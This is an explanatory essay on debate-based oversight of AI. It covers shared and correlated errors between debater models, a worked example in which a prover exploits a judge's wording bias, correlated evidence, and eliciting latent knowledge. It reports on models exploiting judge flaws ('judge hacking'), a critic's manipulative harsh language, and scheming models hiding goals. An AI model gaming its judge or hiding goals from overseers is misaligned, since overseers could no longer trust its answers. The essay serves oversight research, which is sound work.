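Debate training often uses one model for both sides. Kenton and colleagues trained one set of weights to play both Alice and Bob, with different prompts. This makes it harder for Alice to hide anything from Bob, and a copy of the model can still catch careless mistakes, as the gain in their mathematics experiment suggests. But a model that has learned a coherent set of false claims will treat them as true in both roles.

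Suppose a model is certain of all its answers, but 20% of them are wrong. In a prover-estimator debate with three splits and stakes that double each round, Bob's opening probability always agrees with Alice's answer. Alice therefore collects the full opening reward of 1/16 every time, just as she would if she were always right.

This doesn't contradict the soundness theorem, which guarantees only that some Bob could hold her to about 0.05. That Bob needn't know which answers are wrong, since he can give every answer an 80% chance of being right. But he does need to know that the error rate is 20%, and two copies of the model can't learn this from each other. They have to learn it from the judge's verdicts on leaf claims, which act as trusted labels. Training can therefore correct the debaters' shared error if the judge knows better than they do, but not otherwise.

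This case is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee correct answers only where Alice can answer every subclaim correctly. No method can extract a truth that the model never learned. A model that has learned both the truth and a rival account, such as what people would conclude, is more troubling. If the judge's verdicts favor the rival account, training will reward both copies for arguing as if that account were true.

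Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept a fraction p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + r·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, they agree on a wrong answer 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 3.7% when the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 10% when the models always err together.

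Some of these errors can be detected without an answer key. In one of the test's pairs, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they contradict neither themselves nor each other. Their answers form a coherent false labeling of only two claims, which can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without an answer key.

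Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. Contradictions revealed between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the setup, and the rest were consistent reversals like this one. As models become more consistent, they contradict themselves less often even when they are wrong, so the check finds fewer of their errors.

Choosing Bob from a different model family did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates affected false agreement at least as much as the correlation did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

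Choosing Bob from a different model family also has a drawback specific to debate. The soundness guarantee requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. Choosing a less similar Bob, so that the two don't make the same mistakes, puts that shared knowledge at risk, although a model could in principle meet both requirements.

Agreement reached through discussion is no better evidence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), teams of five small models debated rough numerical estimates. Debate reduced the disagreement within a team by 61% to 93%, depending on the dataset, but the teams' estimates were only 2% to 8% better than a single model's.

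### What if the judge is biased?

In the online discussion of prover-estimator debate, a commenter asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding ones as probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose their wording. Bob could predict the judge's biased verdicts and give those as his probabilities, but if those verdicts are inconsistent with one another, Alice can catch him either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself.

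Suppose the main claim is that an operation has a survival rate of at least 90%. The judge accepts this 90% of the time when Alice writes "at least 90% of patients survive", but only 20% of the time when she writes "at most 10% of patients die". Bob's safest opening probability is 55%, halfway between the two acceptance rates. Alice says this is too low and restates the claim in the survival wording, with stakes of 1/2 for consistency and 1 for the judge's verdict.

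- If Bob stays at 55%, Alice gains an average of 0.35 from the judge's verdict.
- If Bob moves to 90%, he agrees with the judge but contradicts his earlier estimate, and Alice gains 0.175.

Alice earns the same amount with the negative wording if she says that 55% is too high. With any other opening probability, one of the two wordings would earn her more. She can therefore gain at least 0.175 from the wording alone, whatever the true survival rate is. A correct answer would earn her 0.25 in total if the judge were unbiased and Bob were honest.

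Irving replied that debate can be seen as a fast way to evaluate a much larger computation, in which people would judge every branch of the argument. Safety then depends on whether that full computation would be safe even with small disturbances, and whether training for debate produces something close to it. Systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe before debate begins. Irving called this a big issue, particularly for plans to have AI systems do safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

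Irving also thought a protocol might tolerate some kinds of bias, and described such a protocol in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. The protocol lets Bob overrule the judge on any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob overrules.

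It isn't clear which questions the fraction should cover. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions might be wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer toward. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The respondent suggested having teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions, which amounts to collecting trusted labels, or raising ε until debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The respondent admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it bases the safety margin on what keeps debate competitive.

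The same commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to one narrow subject may be a tiny fraction of all questions. Bob could then overrule every useful verdict on that subject, and Alice would lose even when she was right. So the protocol can protect against a bias concentrated in one subject only by also giving up true answers on that subject, unless Alice can establish them without the judge.

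Some biases do less harm than this. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes a critic that learned to attack every solution to a math problem in harsh, emotional language. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the accuracy of the solutions kept rising. The result came from a single random seed, but it would make sense if the bias lowered the reward for right and wrong solutions alike, since being right would still give the solver its best chance. A judge with a coherent false belief is more dangerous because it penalizes the truth in particular.

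The case for protocols is strongest when the judge is merely weak. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward will eventually exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. In their experiments, a critic prevented this, and an extra round of debate compensated when they weakened the judge further. They see the human role as designing the rules and auditing the results instead of judging each answer. Good rules can greatly reduce how much a judge has to know, but people still have to notice when the judge is wrong about the claims that decide the debate.

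### Nine pieces of evidence or one?

Prover-estimator debate gives Alice, the prover, little reward for an honest, true answer if her argument for it is fragile. She can strengthen her case with independent evidence, or the judge can trust what the model has learned from experience. Both options raise the elicitation problem again.

Suppose that nine pieces of evidence bear on a claim and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are right is

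126(0.8)⁵(0.2)⁴ + 84(0.8)⁶(0.2)³ + 36(0.8)⁷(0.2)² + 9(0.8)⁸(0.2) + (0.8)⁹ ≈ 98%.

If all nine are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and eight of the nine add nothing. In a case between this and full independence, where they are guaranteed to be right or wrong together 39% of the time and are independent otherwise, the majority is right about 91% of the time.

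The figure of 39% matches the average correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found among nine AI judges from seven model families. They had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By a standard formula for correlated samples, nine votes with that correlation carry as much information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

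Two equally accurate voters who settle ties with a coin flip are exactly as accurate together as either is alone. The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that Kohli predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right.

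In the first version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that voting is safe only if the pieces of evidence are independent, because pieces that fail together can make a false claim look well supported. Establishing independence requires knowing where the evidence came from, so asking the judge about each piece separately is not enough.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give an example in which AI agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Together the papers look convincing, but all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong they may all fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. Irving is a co-author, so this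 criticism doesn't come only from people who favor another approach.

Here debate's remedy depends on the other problem. "All nine pieces are right" and "all nine are wrong" can both be coherent labelings. The probability that all nine are wrong is about one in two million if the errors are independent and 20% if they are fully shared. Checking the nine pieces for contradictions can't show which figure applies. The debaters could argue about independence as a further claim, but their evidence for it might also share a source.

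The other route is to trust the model's confidence. If an honest argument has 30 necessary steps and the judge can justify only 95% confidence in each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%. If the model's experience justifies 99.9% confidence in each, that chance is at most 3%. But the model may have no argument a person could check for the higher figure, so the judge has to know whether the model is reporting what it has learned.

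This supports Barnes and Christiano's view that people must sometimes trust what models learn from data. Much expert judgment requires this trust, but people can do without it for short arguments, machine-checked proofs, and conclusions with many lines of support known to be independent.

### Is it enough to know that an argument is wrong?

Suppose instead that researchers solved elicitation first, by finding enough properties of truth or enough trusted labels to pick out what a model believes. Both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false, so the elicitation method could reveal this. It would also separate obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look just like them, because the debaters believe the conclusion of an honest argument.

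This supports Burns's preference for properties of truth over human oversight. If those properties identified the model's beliefs, a biased judge would not influence the answer. But Burns assumed that the model isn't actively disguising its internal representations.

The method would have to assess the conclusion directly, though, rather than search for the most plausible labeling of the whole argument. Take Alice's argument that 8,051 is prime, which has 24 claims, each saying that a particular prime doesn't divide it. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the number not being prime. Suppose also that if it isn't prime, exactly one of the 24 claims is false, and the model gives each claim the same chance of being the false one.

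| Complete labeling | Probability |
|---|---|
| The number is prime and all 24 claims are true | 10% |
| The number isn't prime and one particular claim is false | 3.75% for each of the 24 possibilities |

Alice's labeling is the single most probable one even though the model assigns a 90% probability to her being wrong, because that 90% is split among 24 other labelings. Her labeling ranks first unless the probability that she is wrong exceeds 96%. This threshold rises with the length of the argument, and with 1,024 leaf claims the probability would have to exceed 99.9%. If the method is used only to decide whether 8,051 is prime, the 24 labelings add up to 90% and the answer is correct.

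Even then, elicitation wouldn't reveal which claim is false, because the model doesn't know. Whether this matters depends on how people will use the answer. To reward a model in training, they may need only the verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct, not on the reasoning behind it. Knowing that a change to a program contains a serious fault is also enough to reject the change, but somebody still has to find the fault to repair the program.

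It is harder to explain why people should believe an elicitation method's verdict. Mathematicians accept the result of a primality test because they can check the proof that the test works. The only evidence that an elicitation method works is its record on questions with known answers, and a method that reports what people would say could have an equally good record. If the elicitation method's verdict contradicted a long argument with no visible flaw, people would have no reasoning behind the verdict to inspect and couldn't tell whether the argument or the method was wrong.

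A verdict without a reason is enough for oversight only if people have other grounds to trust the method on that kind of question. An untrusted verdict could still be useful as a warning. If Alice wins a debate but elicitation indicates that she believes her answer is false, people could check the answer much more thoroughly. This would miss any case in which debate and elicitation make the same error.

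Elicitation may also have to deal with hidden flaws. An additional consistency rule excludes a false labeling only if someone can find where the labeling breaks the rule, and that may take as long as finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Labels for questions whose answers nobody can check alone might have to come from debates.

### Can a debate choose between two coherent labelings?

A natural way to combine the methods is to use elicitation to produce a short list of coherent labelings, as Burns hoped, and have debaters defend them. Suppose Alice defends one labeling and Bob another. They find a claim that the two labelings mark differently, and the judge checks it.

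This can work very well. Suppose that two labelings of 1,000 claims differ on only five. A trusted label on a random claim would distinguish them only 0.5% of the time, but debaters can compare the two lists and pick one of the five. Ten trusted labels are enough to narrow 1,024 candidate labelings to one if each label rules out half of those remaining. Debate would then be a way to choose which claims are worth labeling.

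It can also work when the judge can't check the disputed claim directly. Suppose Alice's labeling marks the claim true, Bob's marks it false, and both agree that certain subclaims would together prove it. Bob's labeling must then mark at least one of those subclaims false. The debaters can follow the disagreement down the tree until they reach a leaf claim, as in the debate about counting primes. Bob's labeling already identifies a subclaim to dispute at each step, so he doesn't have to search for a hidden flaw.

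Obfuscation returns when Bob's labeling lacks those details. These are three possible disputes, the first two about 8,051:

| What Bob defends | Where it differs from Alice's labeling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8,051 is 83 × 97 | At the claim that 83 doesn't divide it | One division shows that Bob is right |
| 8,051 isn't prime, but its factors are unknown | By about four percentage points on each of 24 claims | Three random divisions find the false claim one time in eight |
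| The sun was shining, in a report that doesn't mention sunshine | Only at claims that nobody can check | No available check settles it |

Bob's doubt about each claim in the second row is only as large as the largest gap Barnes and Christiano found in their honest physics trees. A model's real beliefs may often have this form, since knowledge learned from patterns can be reliable about a conclusion but vague about the steps. Someone inventing a false labeling can fill in every detail, so a judge who prefers the more complete account could be drawn to the false one. Prover-estimator debate would let Bob express his doubts without naming a flaw. But he could raise the same doubts about an honest chain of reasoning, so the judge still wouldn't learn which labeling is true.

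In the third row, there may be no hidden flaw, and the result depends on what the judge finds believable. This matters most when one candidate is what the model believes and the other is what a person would conclude. In the stolen diamond example, one debater would defend the model's belief that the diamond is gone, and the other would defend what the video shows. If the video is the judge's only evidence, the debate will favor the false labeling.
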